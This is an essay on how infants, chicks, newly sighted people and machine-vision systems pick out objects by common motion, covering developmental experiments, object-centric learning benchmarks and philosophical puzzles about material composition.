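Susan Hespos and colleagues, in *Five-Month-Old Infants Have Different Expectations for Solids and Liquids* (2009), showed infants how the surface of a cup's contents moved when the cup tilted. A liquid's surface stays roughly level, whereas the surface of a solid stuck in the cup tilts with it. Five-month-olds used this difference to predict whether the contents would pour out or tumble out when the cup was upside down, and whether another object would sink into them or rest on top.

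In a follow-up, *Five-Month-Old Infants Have General Knowledge of How Nonsolid Substances Behave and Interact* (2016), infants of the same age expected water to pass through a grid that would stop a similar-looking solid, and they expected the same of less familiar substances.

Infants therefore use shared motion for more than grouping. If the surface of a cup's contents tilts with the cup, they take the contents to be solid. They also have expectations about things that don't hold together, so they must know more about matter than a principle of cohesion. Their difficulty seems to be in treating a portion of such a substance as one countable thing.

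Hespos (2011) suggests that infants may fail the two-screen experiment because they pay more attention to how much sand there is than to the number of piles. Solid objects usually stay separate, but two piles of sand can become one at any moment, so the number of piles is less useful to know than the number of objects. On this view, the failure doesn't reflect a general inability to remember sand. Rips and Hespos (2015) review the same contrast between solid objects, which infants can follow up to about three, and piles, which they lose count of.

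### A shadow that follows its ball

Shadows are a more direct test of whether infants identify objects by shared information. A shadow moves with the object that casts it and usually stays in one piece, but it isn't a body and doesn't follow the rules infants apply to bodies. It can jump from one surface to another, merge with a second shadow, and move with an object it never touches.

Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998), in *Infant Sensitivity to Shadow Motions*, hung a ball above a white box so that the ball appeared to cast a shadow on the top of the box. They faked the shadow with a cardboard disc under a frosted glass lid so they could move it in ways no real shadow moves. Adults who didn't know the study's purpose tended to judge the display natural when the shadow moved with the ball, and also when the box slid and the shadow stayed still.

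Infants of five months and older noticed the shadow, since they looked longer when it moved than when everything was still. In the main experiment, one group saw the ball move back and forth and another saw the box move. Both groups looked longer when the shadow behaved naturally, moving with the ball or staying in place when the box moved, than when it did the opposite.

Van de Walle and colleagues conclude that the natural events surprised the infants, who expected the shadow to move with the surface it touched. A preference for movement can't explain the results, because the natural event had more movement in one group and less in the other. But a preference for familiar sights could, since infants see real shadows every day and, as the dispute over the rod experiments showed, don't always look longer at what is new. The conclusion is plausible because it fits what infants expect of solid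 objects, but these results alone don't rule out a preference for the familiar.

If the conclusion is right, it is a problem for the idea that infants group things by the information they share. The ball moved about 10 cm, so judging its position to within a centimetre would give about three bits about the position of the natural shadow, while the box underneath would give none. With the two separated boxes, a defender of the proposal could reply that the common motion will probably stop. That reply doesn't work here, because over almost any range of situations a shadow shares more information with the object that casts it than with the surface it falls on.

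Van de Walle and colleagues habituated some infants to a shadow that moved naturally with the ball, then tested what they expected when the box moved. They did the reverse with other infants. Infants who had seen the shadow break one half of the rule about contact did not infer that it would break the other half, and seemed to have no expectation either way. Older children make similar mistakes. They often say that shadows still exist in the dark and take up space, and look puzzled when someone shows them otherwise.

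### One object or two behind the screens

An observer can use common motion to group things only when they are visible at the same time. If an object disappears behind a screen and an object then comes out on the other side, infants never see the two move together, so they need another way to decide whether it is the same object.

Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (*Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, 1995) tested whether infants use an object's path to tell if they are seeing one object or two. In the first experiment, 24 infants of about four months sat in front of a stage with two narrow screens 10 cm apart. Some saw a cylinder go behind one screen, cross the gap, go behind the other and come out at the far end. Others saw a cylinder go behind the first screen and, two seconds later, an identical one come out from behind the second, with nothing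 crossing the gap. With the screens gone, the infants then saw either one cylinder making the whole journey or two cylinders moving in turn. A control group saw only these final displays.

In two such experiments, infants' looking times indicated that they saw one object when the path was continuous and two when it wasn't. Adults judged the events the same way.

The researchers chose the two-second pause to match the time a cylinder would take to travel the hidden distance, so the two events differed only in what happened in the gap. The cylinder on the left gave just as much information about when and where a cylinder would appear on the right, whether there was one cylinder or two. Infants still counted the cylinders differently in the two events, so the connected path mattered and predictability wasn't enough.

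Speed mattered less than continuity. Spelke and colleagues found no evidence that four-month-olds used the time an object took to pass behind a single wide screen to judge how many objects there were. But a 1978 study of eye movements found nearly the opposite. Five-month-olds' tracking was disrupted when an object reappeared too soon, but not when it failed to appear between two screens. Only nine-month-olds reacted to the missing appearance. Spelke and colleagues suggest that young infants know that objects move continuously but can't yet use that knowledge to guide their eyes and hands. This is possible, but it means relying on looking times over eye tracking when the two measures disagree.

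Infants' understanding of object persistence also has gaps. *Limits to Infants' Knowledge of Objects* (Wynn and Chiang, 1998) reports that eight-month-olds reacted when an object magically disappeared but not when one magically appeared. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, a 2014 review by Chris Fields, says that four-month-olds tolerate larger changes of speed behind a screen than older infants do, and don't recognise an object that has bounced while out of sight.

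Adults are good at tracking objects that briefly disappear, if the objects seem to pass behind something. In *Tracking Multiple Items Through Occlusion*, Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999) asked people to track several items moving unpredictably among others. Losing sight of the items completely for a moment did not impair tracking, provided that each item disappeared and reappeared gradually along a fixed edge, as an object does when it passes behind a surface.

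### When a difference in kind counts

The wooden chair's geometry was the latent shared by its states at different times. If infants used such lasting features to identify objects over time, they should notice when an object that comes out from behind a screen is nothing like the one that went in.

Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' metaphysics*, brought two objects of different kinds out from behind a screen, one at a time, and returned each before the other appeared. They then removed the screen to show either both objects or only one. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the single object than their usual preference for two would predict. Ten-month-olds looked just as they did when they hadn't seen the objects come and go. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, describe another condition in which both objects were briefly in view at once. Infants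 of both ages succeeded in that condition, so the task itself was not too hard for the ten-month-olds.

Xu and Carey conjecture that young infants have only the general concept of an object, which they apply by tracing where things are and how they move, and that they later acquire concepts of particular kinds of thing, with their own rules for counting. Xu, Carey and Quint (2004), in *The emergence of kind-based object individuation in infancy*, found that 12-month-old infants inferred two objects from a difference in shape between kinds, but not from differences within a kind. An observer who only wanted to know which features last should infer two objects from either type of difference.

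The estimate of 10 to 12 months depends on the method. In *Object individuation in young infants*, Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) showed infants a ball going behind a screen and either a ball or a box coming out. The screen was either wide enough to hide both a ball and a box or too narrow. By four and a half months, infants treated a ball going in and a ball coming out as one object, which would fit behind either screen, and a ball and a box as two objects, which would fit only behind the wide one. Wilcox and Baillargeon attribute the disagreement with Xu and Carey's results to the demands of the tasks. Infants in their own task had to judge whether a single continuing event made sense, while Xu and Carey's infants had to remember one event and compare it with a new display after the screen had gone. So 12 months is a poor estimate of when infants can first use features to tell objects apart.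 Even so, when an object disappears briefly, infants and adults usually give its path more weight than its features.

Over longer periods, an object's path is not enough to identify it. Fields points out that an infant whose toy has moved while the infant was asleep could recognise it only by using its features.

### Shared information or connected bodies

The experiments with crackers, blocks and sand fit two explanations. Infants may track the information that parts share, which would give them good reason to stop tracking a pyramid as one object after seeing its blocks move separately, because the position of one block no longer reliably predicts the positions of the others. Or they may use a narrower rule that only connected, bounded bodies count as objects, which would exclude a pyramid that comes apart.

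The shadow and cylinder experiments are more informative because they separate shared information from physical connection. The shadow's position depends on the ball's, but the shadow touches the box, and infants apparently expected it to go with the box. The two cylinders' movements were perfectly timed to each other but did not form a connected path, and infants counted two cylinders. Four-month-olds also ignored the synchronised flashing of a rod's ends and treated two boxes as separate when there was a visible gap between them. Together these results favour the narrower rule, though the evidence on shadows is less secure than the rest.

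Shared information could still explain why the rule is useful, since the parts of most connected things keep moving together. The rule would let an infant identify such things without first watching them long enough to learn how their parts are related, and it would fail mainly in unusual cases such as shadows. None of these experiments tests this idea. A researcher could test it by varying how reliably contact predicts shared motion in what infants see and checking whether their expectations change.

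### Whether the rule belongs to vision

Psychologists also disagree about what kind of mental process applies the rule. In the 1980s Spelke thought that vision supplies only surfaces and that people divide the world into things by a form of thought. By 1990 she thought her principles might be central to both perception and reasoning.

Scholl argues that at least some of them belong to mid-level vision, which comes after the detection of edges and colours but before recognition and deliberate thought. On this view, infants and adults share a visual system whose object files work properly only for things that stay in one piece, and infants don't reason that a cracker should do so. Scholl's best evidence is that research on infants has predicted results in adults, and vice versa. The infant experiments with sand led to those with adults and pouring targets, and the adult experiments with splitting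 circles led to those with infants and splitting crackers.

In her book *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke accepts part of this: "I believe there is truth to this view", as Scholl quotes her. She now says her original proposal was wrong, because adults turned out to share the system found in infants. But she still places infants' knowledge of objects between perception and belief, for reasons that Scholl disputes. She argues that this knowledge is abstract, and he answers that mid-level vision also ignores many surface details. She argues that perception deals with visible surfaces, not the bodies they belong to, and he cites experiments in which adults' vision seems to extract the shape of an object under a cloth. Finally, she argues that infants' representations outlast momentary perception, and he replies that object files can survive interruptions of at least eight seconds, and possibly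 much longer.

Scholl acknowledges that the match is imperfect. Infants' tracking of objects can depend on the words people use for them, whereas mid-level vision seems largely unaffected by language. Adults' vision also seems to extract facts about how an object got its shape, but nobody has shown that infants' knowledge of objects includes such facts. Without a principled way to predict which abilities should match, it is hard to say what result would refute the proposal.

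Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, also give perception the main role, but emphasise how it changes with age. They propose that young infants need several cues together to see an object persist behind a screen, whereas infants a few months older need fewer. This fits the finding that two-month-olds see the ends of a moving rod as connected only when enough of the rod is visible. It is less clear how a purely visual account would explain the finding that infants worked out by touch whether two hidden rings were connected.

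## Newly sighted people, newborn chicks and machine vision

Infants see the two ends of a partly hidden rod as one object when the ends move together, but infants are all young humans with similar eyes. If an object is a natural latent over its parts, observers with very different histories should also find it, provided they can sense the parts and have a use for predicting them. Researchers have studied people who first saw clearly years after birth, chicks whose visual experience they controlled from hatching, and computer programs that learn from video.

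### People who gained sight late

Ostrovsky, Sinha and colleagues (2009), in *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness*, studied three people in India who were born blind and treated between the ages of 7 and 29. Soon after treatment, they had great difficulty dividing still images into objects. They tended to treat each region of a different colour or brightness as a separate object. When two outlined shapes overlapped, they often picked out the overlap as a third object. Sighted adults follow each edge smoothly through the crossing and notice how the edges meet, but these clues hardly helped the newly sighted.

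Motion helped them a great deal, and the overlapping shapes show why. In a still picture of a circle and a square, the overlap has a closed outline, like the circle. If the circle slides across the square, its whole outline moves together, so the position of one piece predicts the positions of the others. But the outline of the overlap changes shape, because one side belongs to the circle and the other to the square.

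Motion also seems to have helped the newly sighted people learn to recognise things that were not moving. The objects they could name in photographs were mostly things that move in everyday life, such as animals and vehicles. After 10 to 18 months of visual experience, they did better on still images. Spelke proposed that infants also start with motion and learn the other clues later.

The study had only three participants, who had handled objects all their lives and so already knew that solid things hold together. They may also have had some visual experience, since many people with dense cataracts can see light and large moving shadows. Their new eyesight was blurred, which makes a junction between two lines harder to see than a large moving shape. Blur alone would explain the later improvement only if their eyesight became sharper over the same months.

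An earlier case suggests that people can learn much of this even after years of blindness. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* (2006) describes a woman, S.R.D., who was born blind and had cataract surgery at 12. Twenty years later her eyesight was still not sharp, but she was proficient at mid-level and high-level visual tasks.

### Chicks raised with one object

A chick can walk and see within hours of hatching, so an experimenter can control everything it sees before a test. Chicks also imprint: they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore find out what a chick recognises by offering it two objects and recording which one it approaches.

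In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks individually with a red cardboard triangle. On their third day of life, the chicks preferred a partly covered triangle to separate fragments of one. The chicks had already seen the whole triangle, so they may have matched the visible pieces to their memory of it, which the infants watching Kellman and Spelke's rod could not do.

In 2021, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood published a closer test of how chicks separate an object from its surroundings. They raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where screens showed a single object on a single natural background. The chicks later recognised the object equally well on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds, so they had not just learned the whole picture. The chicks needed motion to develop this ability.

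These chicks could not have learned that objects in general move as units by comparing many objects. However, they saw one object for days from many angles, which gave them ample evidence about how its parts move. The experiment therefore shows that chicks don't need to see a wide variety of objects, but it does not show whether they hatch with a rule about common motion or learn one quickly.

In another experiment from the same laboratory, published in 2024, the Woods, Spelke and others tested whether experience can overturn what chicks expect of hidden objects. Chicks that had never seen one object hide another still searched correctly for an object that went out of sight. The researchers raised other chicks in a virtual world where a hidden object always reappeared somewhere else. These chicks saw thousands of such events and no normal ones, but they behaved like chicks that had seen objects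 stay where they were hidden.

The second result counts against the idea that animals find objects by tracking whatever information is shared. In the virtual world, an object's disappearance at one place reliably predicted its appearance at another, but the chicks did not use this evidence. They seem to have a fixed expectation that suits the ordinary world. However, the experiment tested object persistence and did not vary how reliably the parts of an object moved together.

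### When a program can recover objects

A program that receives only images has to work out which pixels belong together. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, asked when it can do this without labels. This requires some assumption about how scenes produce images, because many different sets of hidden variables could produce the same images.

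In Brady and colleagues' model, each object has its own group of latent variables, called a slot, which might include its position, size and colour. An unknown function turns the slots into an image. They assume that each pixel depends on at most one slot (compositionality) and that, however one object's pixels are split into two groups, the groups share information (irreducibility).

To define sharing exactly, they consider how each pixel would change if one nudged each latent variable. The rank of this table of changes counts the independent ways in which the latents can alter the pixels. Two groups of pixels $S_1$ and $S_2$ share information if

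$$\text{rank}(S_1 \cup S_2) < \text{rank}(S_1) + \text{rank}(S_2)$$

For example, suppose a slot contains only the six numbers that describe a rigid body's pose, and each half of the body shows enough detail to reveal all six. Each half has rank 6, and so does the whole body, because both halves depend on the same six numbers. Two bodies that can move separately also have rank 6 each, but their combined rank is 12, so they share nothing.

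Brady and colleagues prove that a program will recover the true objects if the scene can be reconstructed from the program's slots without losing information and each pixel in the reconstruction depends on only one slot. The program's slots then match the true ones one to one, though they may come in a different order and describe each object with different numbers.

The proof works by counting how many numbers each slot can hold. Suppose there are two rigid bodies and a program has two slots, each holding six numbers. If the program puts half of each body in each slot, each slot would need twelve numbers, because each half-body needs six. The program must then either lose information or let some pixels depend on both slots, and either breaks one of the conditions.

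Unlike the theorem on translating latents, this result doesn't need a list of which parts go together. The program works that out by assuming that the world consists of separate slots, each with its own pixels.

The rank condition also differs from a natural latent because it doesn't depend on probabilities. Objects can be strongly correlated and still count as separate, as long as every combination of their latents is possible. Two boxes that nearly always move together count as two if they could ever move apart. This is a precise version of the defender's reply about the boxes with a visible gap. If the boxes could never move apart, one pose would describe both and they would count as one object, despite the gap.

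Parts can form one object without sharing a full pose. A laptop can move in seven ways, six for its pose and one for its hinge. The lid and the base each have rank 6 and together have rank 7, which is less than the 12 they would have if they moved independently, so they belong to the same object.

The assumptions don't hold in some common situations. If a ball casts a shadow on a box, the shaded pixels depend on both the ball and the box, so compositionality fails. An object completely hidden behind a screen affects no pixels, so no program could recover it from that image. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how an observer keeps track of hidden objects.

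Brady and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data and found that programs that met the two conditions recovered the true slots. Existing programs also tended to recover objects better when they came closer to meeting the conditions, although their designers had not explicitly trained them for compositionality.

Slot-based programs have since improved on real video. *iSEE* (2026) describes a system that splits each slot into a part for appearance and a part for position, much like the chair's lasting geometry and changing pose. The researchers score its groups of foreground pixels out of 100 for how well they match the true objects. When both systems use the same type of encoder, iSEE scores 9.5 points higher than a competitor, SlotContrast, on real driving video and 2.1 to 3.5 points higher on computer-generated scenes.

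### Finding the links of a robot arm

A program that can track points in three dimensions can test directly which points belong to one rigid body. *Disentangled Object-Centric Configuration Representation Learning for Articulated Robot Arms* (Nikovski, 2025) does this for a robot arm of unknown construction, using a depth camera. The method needs no neural network. It relies on the vision scientist Shimon Ullman's principle that if a set of moving elements can be interpreted as a rigid body in only one way, an observer should interpret it that way.

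For every pair of points, the method calculates the variance of the distance between them over time. It divides this by the variance that measurement noise alone would produce to get a statistic called F. The points could be on the same rigid link if F is close to 1, but probably aren't if it is much larger. The method then converts F into a dissimilarity, which is about 0.5 for points that keep a constant distance and approaches 1 as the evidence against a constant distance grows. An ordinary clustering algorithm uses these values to group the points.

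For example, points A and B are on the upper arm, 40 and 16 cm from the elbow, and points C and D are on the forearm, 12 and 30 cm from it. A camera records the arm when it is straight, bent by 60 degrees and bent by 90 degrees. Suppose that noise gives each measured distance between two points a standard deviation of 1 cm. For simplicity, the table shows the true distances, and it uses the noise variance as the measured variance for the two pairs whose distance stays constant.

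| Pair | Straight (cm) | Bent 60° (cm) | Bent 90° (cm) | F | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | 24 | 24 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C and D | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 52 | 47.2 | 41.8 | 26 | 0.96 |
| A and D | 70 | 60.8 | 50 | 100 | 0.99 |
| B and C | 28 | 24.3 | 20 | 16 | 0.94 |
| B and D | 46 | 40.4 | 34 | 36 | 0.97 |

The low values group A with B and C with D, and these pairs are the two links. Nikovski's method would then discard both pairs, because calculating a body's pose requires at least three points, but more points on each link would solve this. Once the poses are known, the method uses the links' motion relative to each other to determine their order and whether each joint turns or slides.

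The test identifies bodies by finding distances that stay the same while the pose changes, so it requires the arm to move. If the elbow never bent during the recording, all six distances would be constant and the method would find one link. A point on the elbow's axis fits both links equally well, because its distance from each of the four points stays constant, but the method has to assign it to one.

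### Poking a picture

A program that has learned from video can predict what would move in a still photograph. Some researchers now use "Spelke object" to mean a collection of physical stuff that moves together under everyday physical actions. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (2022) introduced EISEN, a system that learned from unlabelled video whether pairs of points were likely to move together and used this to divide still images into objects.

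A year later, *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) divided pictures into objects using CWM, a program that predicts video frames. The user moves a small patch of the picture, and CWM predicts what the rest would look like. Pixels that move with the patch belong to the same object. CWM gives only one prediction for each prompt, so when several outcomes are plausible, it averages them and produces a blur. For example, if someone pulls a person's hand, the arm might move alone or the whole person might move.

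In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) trained SpelkeNet, a seven-billion-parameter network, on about 7,000 hours of video. It predicts probabilities for how each patch of an image will move. To find an object, they applied a "virtual poke", an input specifying that the camera is still and one patch moves in a certain direction. They repeated this for eight directions, with three predictions for each, and averaged how closely every other patch's predicted motion matched the poke. The patches whose average exceeded a threshold were taken to be the object.

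They also built a test called SpelkeBench from about 550 photographs and robot-camera images in which movable things are outlined. A program receives one point on an object and must find the object's outline. The test measures average overlap and recall. The overlap for an object is the area inside both the program's outline and the true one, divided by the area inside at least one of them. Recall is the fraction of objects whose overlap exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99.

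| System | Recall | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Slot Attention | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| EISEN | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| CWM | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SAM2 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| SpelkeNet | 0.54 | 0.68 |

SAM2, a leading segmentation program trained on large numbers of human annotations, often outlines logos or areas of skin, which look distinct but don't move separately. When the programs had to find every object without being given a point, SAM2 found more objects than SpelkeNet (recall of 0.62 against 0.46). But many of its outlines matched no object, so its precision was lower (0.11 against 0.35).

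The figures for the slot program and EISEN come from *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026). EISEN's two scores appear under CWM in another table in that paper, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The paper's own system, PSI, has the same scores as SpelkeNet on this test to three decimal places. PSI can also find parts that move separately, such as the lid of a laptop. On a test of such parts, its average overlap was 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best earlier system.

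One experiment with PSI is relevant to the mediation condition. The network can predict each patch's motion in turn, taking earlier predictions into account, or it can treat the patches as independent given the picture and the poke. With eight pokes, the first method gave an average overlap of 0.67 and the second 0.64. The network can therefore find an object's outline almost as well from just the picture and the motion of one patch, although outlines are a much coarser test than the exact motion of every part.

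When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom object in a stack, SpelkeNet's segment included everything on top of it. Common motion again fails to separate things that rest on one another, as with Spelke's horse and rider.

### Learning from a child's point of view

SpelkeNet learned from far more varied video than any infant sees. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The program is given one complete frame and a tenth of the next, and learns to predict the rest of that second frame. Like CWM, it makes a single prediction, and the researchers find objects by moving a patch and seeing what moves with it.

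A version with 170 million parameters reached an average overlap of 0.50 on SpelkeBench. Aw and colleagues also trained the program on only 132 hours from one child, and report that it did about as well on most tasks. The program needed about 70 percent of its training to make most of its eventual progress in finding objects, compared with 5 percent for judging depth, though the tests differ too much in difficulty for a fair comparison.

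These results show that a learner can pick up which things move together from a child's visual experience, without that knowledge depending on an inborn concept of an object. The network learns to predict pixels, but Aw and colleagues acknowledge that they built in the procedure for using what it learns, which is to move a patch, compare the predictions and count whatever moves as one object. They suggest that similar procedures might have evolved in children.

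Even with the same videos, the results also depend on how the designers set up the prediction task. When they hid patches equally in both frames but gave the program the same total amount of information, the poking procedure worked much worse.

### What agreement between observers can show

Agreement between observers is good evidence about the world only to the extent that they reached it independently. Newly sighted adults and infants belong to the same species, and people and chicks inherited eyes and much of their brain structure from a distant common ancestor. They may all rely on motion because they inherited the same solution, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But evolution would have been unlikely to preserve that solution if common motion had been a poor guide to which things hold together, so their agreement could still reflect how the world is structured.

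The main worry about evidence from machines is that their designers assumed the conclusion. Nikovski's method finds sets of points with constant distances because he designed it to look for them. Its success would confirm that robot arms have rigid links, which was already known. Brady and colleagues likewise assume that the parts of one object share information and then prove what follows. SpelkeBench's makers chose its objects by inspecting pictures, without pushing anything to see what moved, so it tests whether programs agree with people about what would move together.

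The video predictors provide better evidence, because their training never specifies what an object is. The effect of a poke spreads across an object and mostly stops at its edge because the parts of objects move together in the videos. This regularity comes from the world, or at least from the parts of it that people film. But the researchers still decide to count the resulting group of pixels as one object.

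Venkatesh and colleagues also tested DINO, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled images by comparing different views of the same image. These networks tend to merge neighbouring objects of the same category because they represent such objects in similar ways. A network can therefore be good at finding shared information and still fail to separate individual objects, because the information it finds may be what two dogs have in common instead of what the parts of one dog have in common.

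Comparing observers in a world where the usual regularities fail would be more informative. If separate things always moved in step in its training videos, a predictor like SpelkeNet would probably treat them as one object, because it learns only from those videos. The chicks that watched hidden objects change places thousands of times did not adapt in this way. Animals and programs that agree in the ordinary world may therefore use quite different methods to find objects.

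## Thought experiments about where an object ends

SpelkeNet grouped a whole stack of objects together because they would move together. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644; modernised text, 2008), René Descartes defined a single body by common motion, and under that definition the grouping is hard to call a mistake. Philosophers have since invented many cases to test rules about what counts as one object, and most of them also apply to the proposal about the Moon.

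### One body is whatever moves together

Descartes had few ways to tell bodies apart other than by their motion. He argued that matter is nothing but extension in length, breadth and depth. A pebble loses its hardness when ground to powder, and some stones have no colour, so he concluded that neither hardness nor colour belongs to the nature of matter. He also denied that empty space is possible. His universe is therefore one uniform stuff without gaps, and all its variety comes from how its parts move.

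Brading (2012), in *Newton's law-constitutive approach to bodies*, quotes Descartes's definition of one body as "everything which is simultaneously transported". The parts of a body may also move relative to one another. For Descartes, strictly speaking, a body moves when it leaves the bodies touching it, which we treat as at rest, and comes into contact with others.

The definition fails for things that aren't moving. If two bricks lie side by side, nothing in their motion marks where one ends and the other begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics* points out that a resting body would blend into the matter around it. Brading cites Daniel Garber's conclusion that, on this definition, no two bodies could be at rest relative to each other. That undermines Descartes's own physics, in which three of the seven rules of collision describe a moving body hitting a stationary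 one. It also undermines his claim that the particles of a hard body hold together simply because they are at rest relative to one another, since by his definition they would not be separate particles.

Passengers are another difficulty. Descartes describes someone walking along the deck of a ship with a watch in a pocket. The wheels of the watch have their own motion but also share the motion of the walker, the ship, the sea and perhaps Earth. He says that the watch and the walker form a single piece of matter. By the same reasoning, a passenger asleep in a deckchair would be part of the ship.

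The theory of natural latents gives the same result, even for passengers who are awake. Anyone who sees a passenger on deck can work out where the ship is, and once they know that, the passenger's spot on deck gives no further information about where the funnel is. Both conditions therefore hold, and the passenger's wandering is like the loose dust in Tycho.

The best-known objection is that Descartes defines motion in terms of bodies and bodies in terms of motion, which Brading calls "at best, a rather tight circle". The Stanford Encyclopedia considers whether he meant the two notions to be equally basic. But he also classed motion as a mode, a way that matter can be, which makes motion depend on matter.

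Brading suggests bringing the laws of nature into the account of physical bodies, so that bodies are whatever satisfies the laws. She finds this strategy implicit in Descartes and explicit in Newton. Under it, we divide up the whole world at once, in whatever way makes the laws true, rather than picking out bodies one at a time and then looking for laws about them.

### Two people who can't let go

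In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen asked more generally what has to be true of some things for them to compose a further thing. Things compose a whole if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the whole overlaps at least one of them. An informative answer to his question can't use notions like "part" and "whole". He also put the question practically, asking what someone would have to do to the things to make them compose something.

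Pushing things together until they touch does not make them into a new object. When two people shake hands, no third object comes into existence and then vanishes when they let go. Van Inwagen argues that fastening things together is not enough either. Holloway Quarterly (2016), a blog with notes on the book, retells his example of two men who become paralysed while shaking hands and can't separate. There are still only two men. Nor would there be a new object if their hands stuck together so firmly that nobody could pull them apart without breaking them. Van Inwagen also considers fusion, in which two things merge with no visible seam, and imagines a mad scientist who surgically joins several children.

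These cases show that bonding things together doesn't always make them one object, but they all involve people, whom we have strong reasons to count separately. If a carpenter glues two planks edge to edge, it seems natural to say there is now a tabletop. Someone could accept van Inwagen's judgement about the men and still think that gluing planks together makes them one object.

Van Inwagen holds that things compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life or there is only one of them (Sider 1993, *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk*). On this view, cats and particles without parts exist, but tabletops, ships and moons don't. He argues that this is compatible with what people ordinarily say, because we can restate "there is a chair here" as a claim about particles arranged in the shape of a chair.

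His answer is one of several types. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* groups together the views that things compose something only under certain conditions. It contrasts them with universalism (any things compose something), nihilism (things never compose anything) and deflationist views, which treat the question as less deep than it looks.

### Composition by kind

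Kathrin Koslicki defends ordinary objects with a different restriction. In *Unity* (2018), she holds that some things compose an object of a certain kind when they meet that kind's structural requirements. These specify the sorts of parts, their arrangement, and sometimes their number. A water molecule needs two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom in the right arrangement. A screwdriver needs a handle, a shaft and a tip hard enough to turn a screw. The paralysed men don't meet the requirements of any familiar kind, so they don't compose anything.

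The rule relies on an independent list of kinds, which Koslicki says must come from science and common sense. With such a list, it handles the Moon well. If the relevant kind is a body that its own gravity has made nearly round, half of the Moon doesn't qualify. But the rule then explains the Moon as one instance of a category that also includes Europa and Titan, whereas the proposal was meant to explain individual objects without using a category.

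Koslicki also discusses a test that is closer to the idea of shared information. Nicholas Rescher and Paul Oppenheim suggested in 1955 that the parts of a genuine whole must depend on one another in a lawful way. In their example, magnetic needles stuck in corks float in a basin of water beneath a fixed magnet. The corks form rings, and the distance between neighbours depends on the number and strength of the magnets. Rescher and Oppenheim wanted a test that these corks would pass and three stones on three continents would fail.

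Koslicki objects that the stones also pass the test of depending on one another, because the same physical forces connect everything in the universe, however weakly. One could also require that the parts depend on nothing outside the whole, but then only the entire universe would pass. Measuring the dependence in bits helps distinguish the stones from a single object, since they share almost no information, but it doesn't determine how many bits the parts of an object must share.

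### Half the Moon, and the Moon with a lander

The craters in the northern half of the Moon share a pose as fully as the craters of the whole Moon do. If the Moon were uniformly dense, the centre of its northern half would be about 650 kilometres north of the Moon's centre. Anyone with a lunar map could calculate either centre from the other, and both halves turn together, so the pose of the half and the pose of the whole carry the same information. The same is true of the Moon without one of its rocks, and of the Moon with an abandoned lander on it.

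Redundancy causes the problem. If any one part is enough to determine the latent, so is any collection of parts, and the latent doesn't determine which collection is the Moon. A reader of *The Concepts* raised a similar worry about categories. Grey, three-legged dogs share everything that dogs in general share, plus a little more, so it is unclear why an observer would learn the concept of a dog instead of one of the many narrower concepts.

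Exceptions like the lander aren't rare. The laser reflectors on the Moon are useful because they move exactly as the ground does, yet they aren't parts of the Moon.

### The problem of the many

Removing a single rock leads to a puzzle that Peter Unger set out in 1980 using examples such as clouds. A cloud thins out gradually, so many slightly different collections of droplets seem to be equally good candidates for being the cloud. It seems to follow that there are either many clouds or none.

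David Lewis discussed the puzzle in *Many, But Almost One*. Koslicki's *Mereological Sums and Singular Terms* explains Lewis's view with a cat named Bruce. One candidate for Bruce is all the cat tissue except a certain molecule, and another is all of it except a different molecule. Koslicki also imagines a simple world where a cat consists of two atoms of earth, two of air, three of fire and one of water. Three earth atoms in the right place would give three candidates, one for each way of choosing two of them. If it were unclear whether each of ten boulders belonged to the Moon, the Moon would have 1,024 candidates.

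Lewis replied that the candidates overlap so much that they are almost the same thing. Nobody has decided which of them the name "Bruce" refers to, and nobody needs to, just as nobody has decided exactly how many grains make a heap.

The theory of natural latents supports this reply. Removing a one-tonne boulder from the lunar surface moves the Moon's centre of mass by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, thousands of times less than the width of an atom, so two observers who disagree about whether the boulder is part of the Moon will make the same predictions about where the Moon is. But the reply doesn't work for the northern half, because it isn't almost the same thing as the whole Moon.

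Lewis had another idea that does exclude the half. He thought that some things are better candidates than others for a name to refer to, because their boundaries coincide with sharp changes in basic physical properties. The density and chemical composition of matter change abruptly where Bruce ends, but not at the edge of a cat-shaped region of air and carpet that is always a few steps behind him, or at the Moon's equator.

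Koslicki doubts that these properties are enough, because a collection of undetached rabbit parts contrasts with its surroundings as sharply as a rabbit does. In a case she takes from Gareth Evans, several brown rabbits sit with their white tails touching. The tails may form a white patch as large as a rabbit, but nobody would say there is a white rabbit there. To use "white rabbit" correctly, speakers must already know where each rabbit begins and ends. Koslicki thinks it is better to start with whole objects than to derive their boundaries from properties.

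Pose works better than colour in Evans's case, because when one rabbit hops away, its tail goes with it and the other tails stay behind. Each tail therefore shares a pose with its own rabbit. Pose also excludes Lewis's trout-turkey, the front half of a trout plus the back half of a turkey, each still attached to the rest of its animal, because the position of the trout's head doesn't indicate where the turkey's legs are. The theory is good at excluding combinations of things that move separately. Its only difficulty is with things that move together.

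### Taking everything that shares the pose

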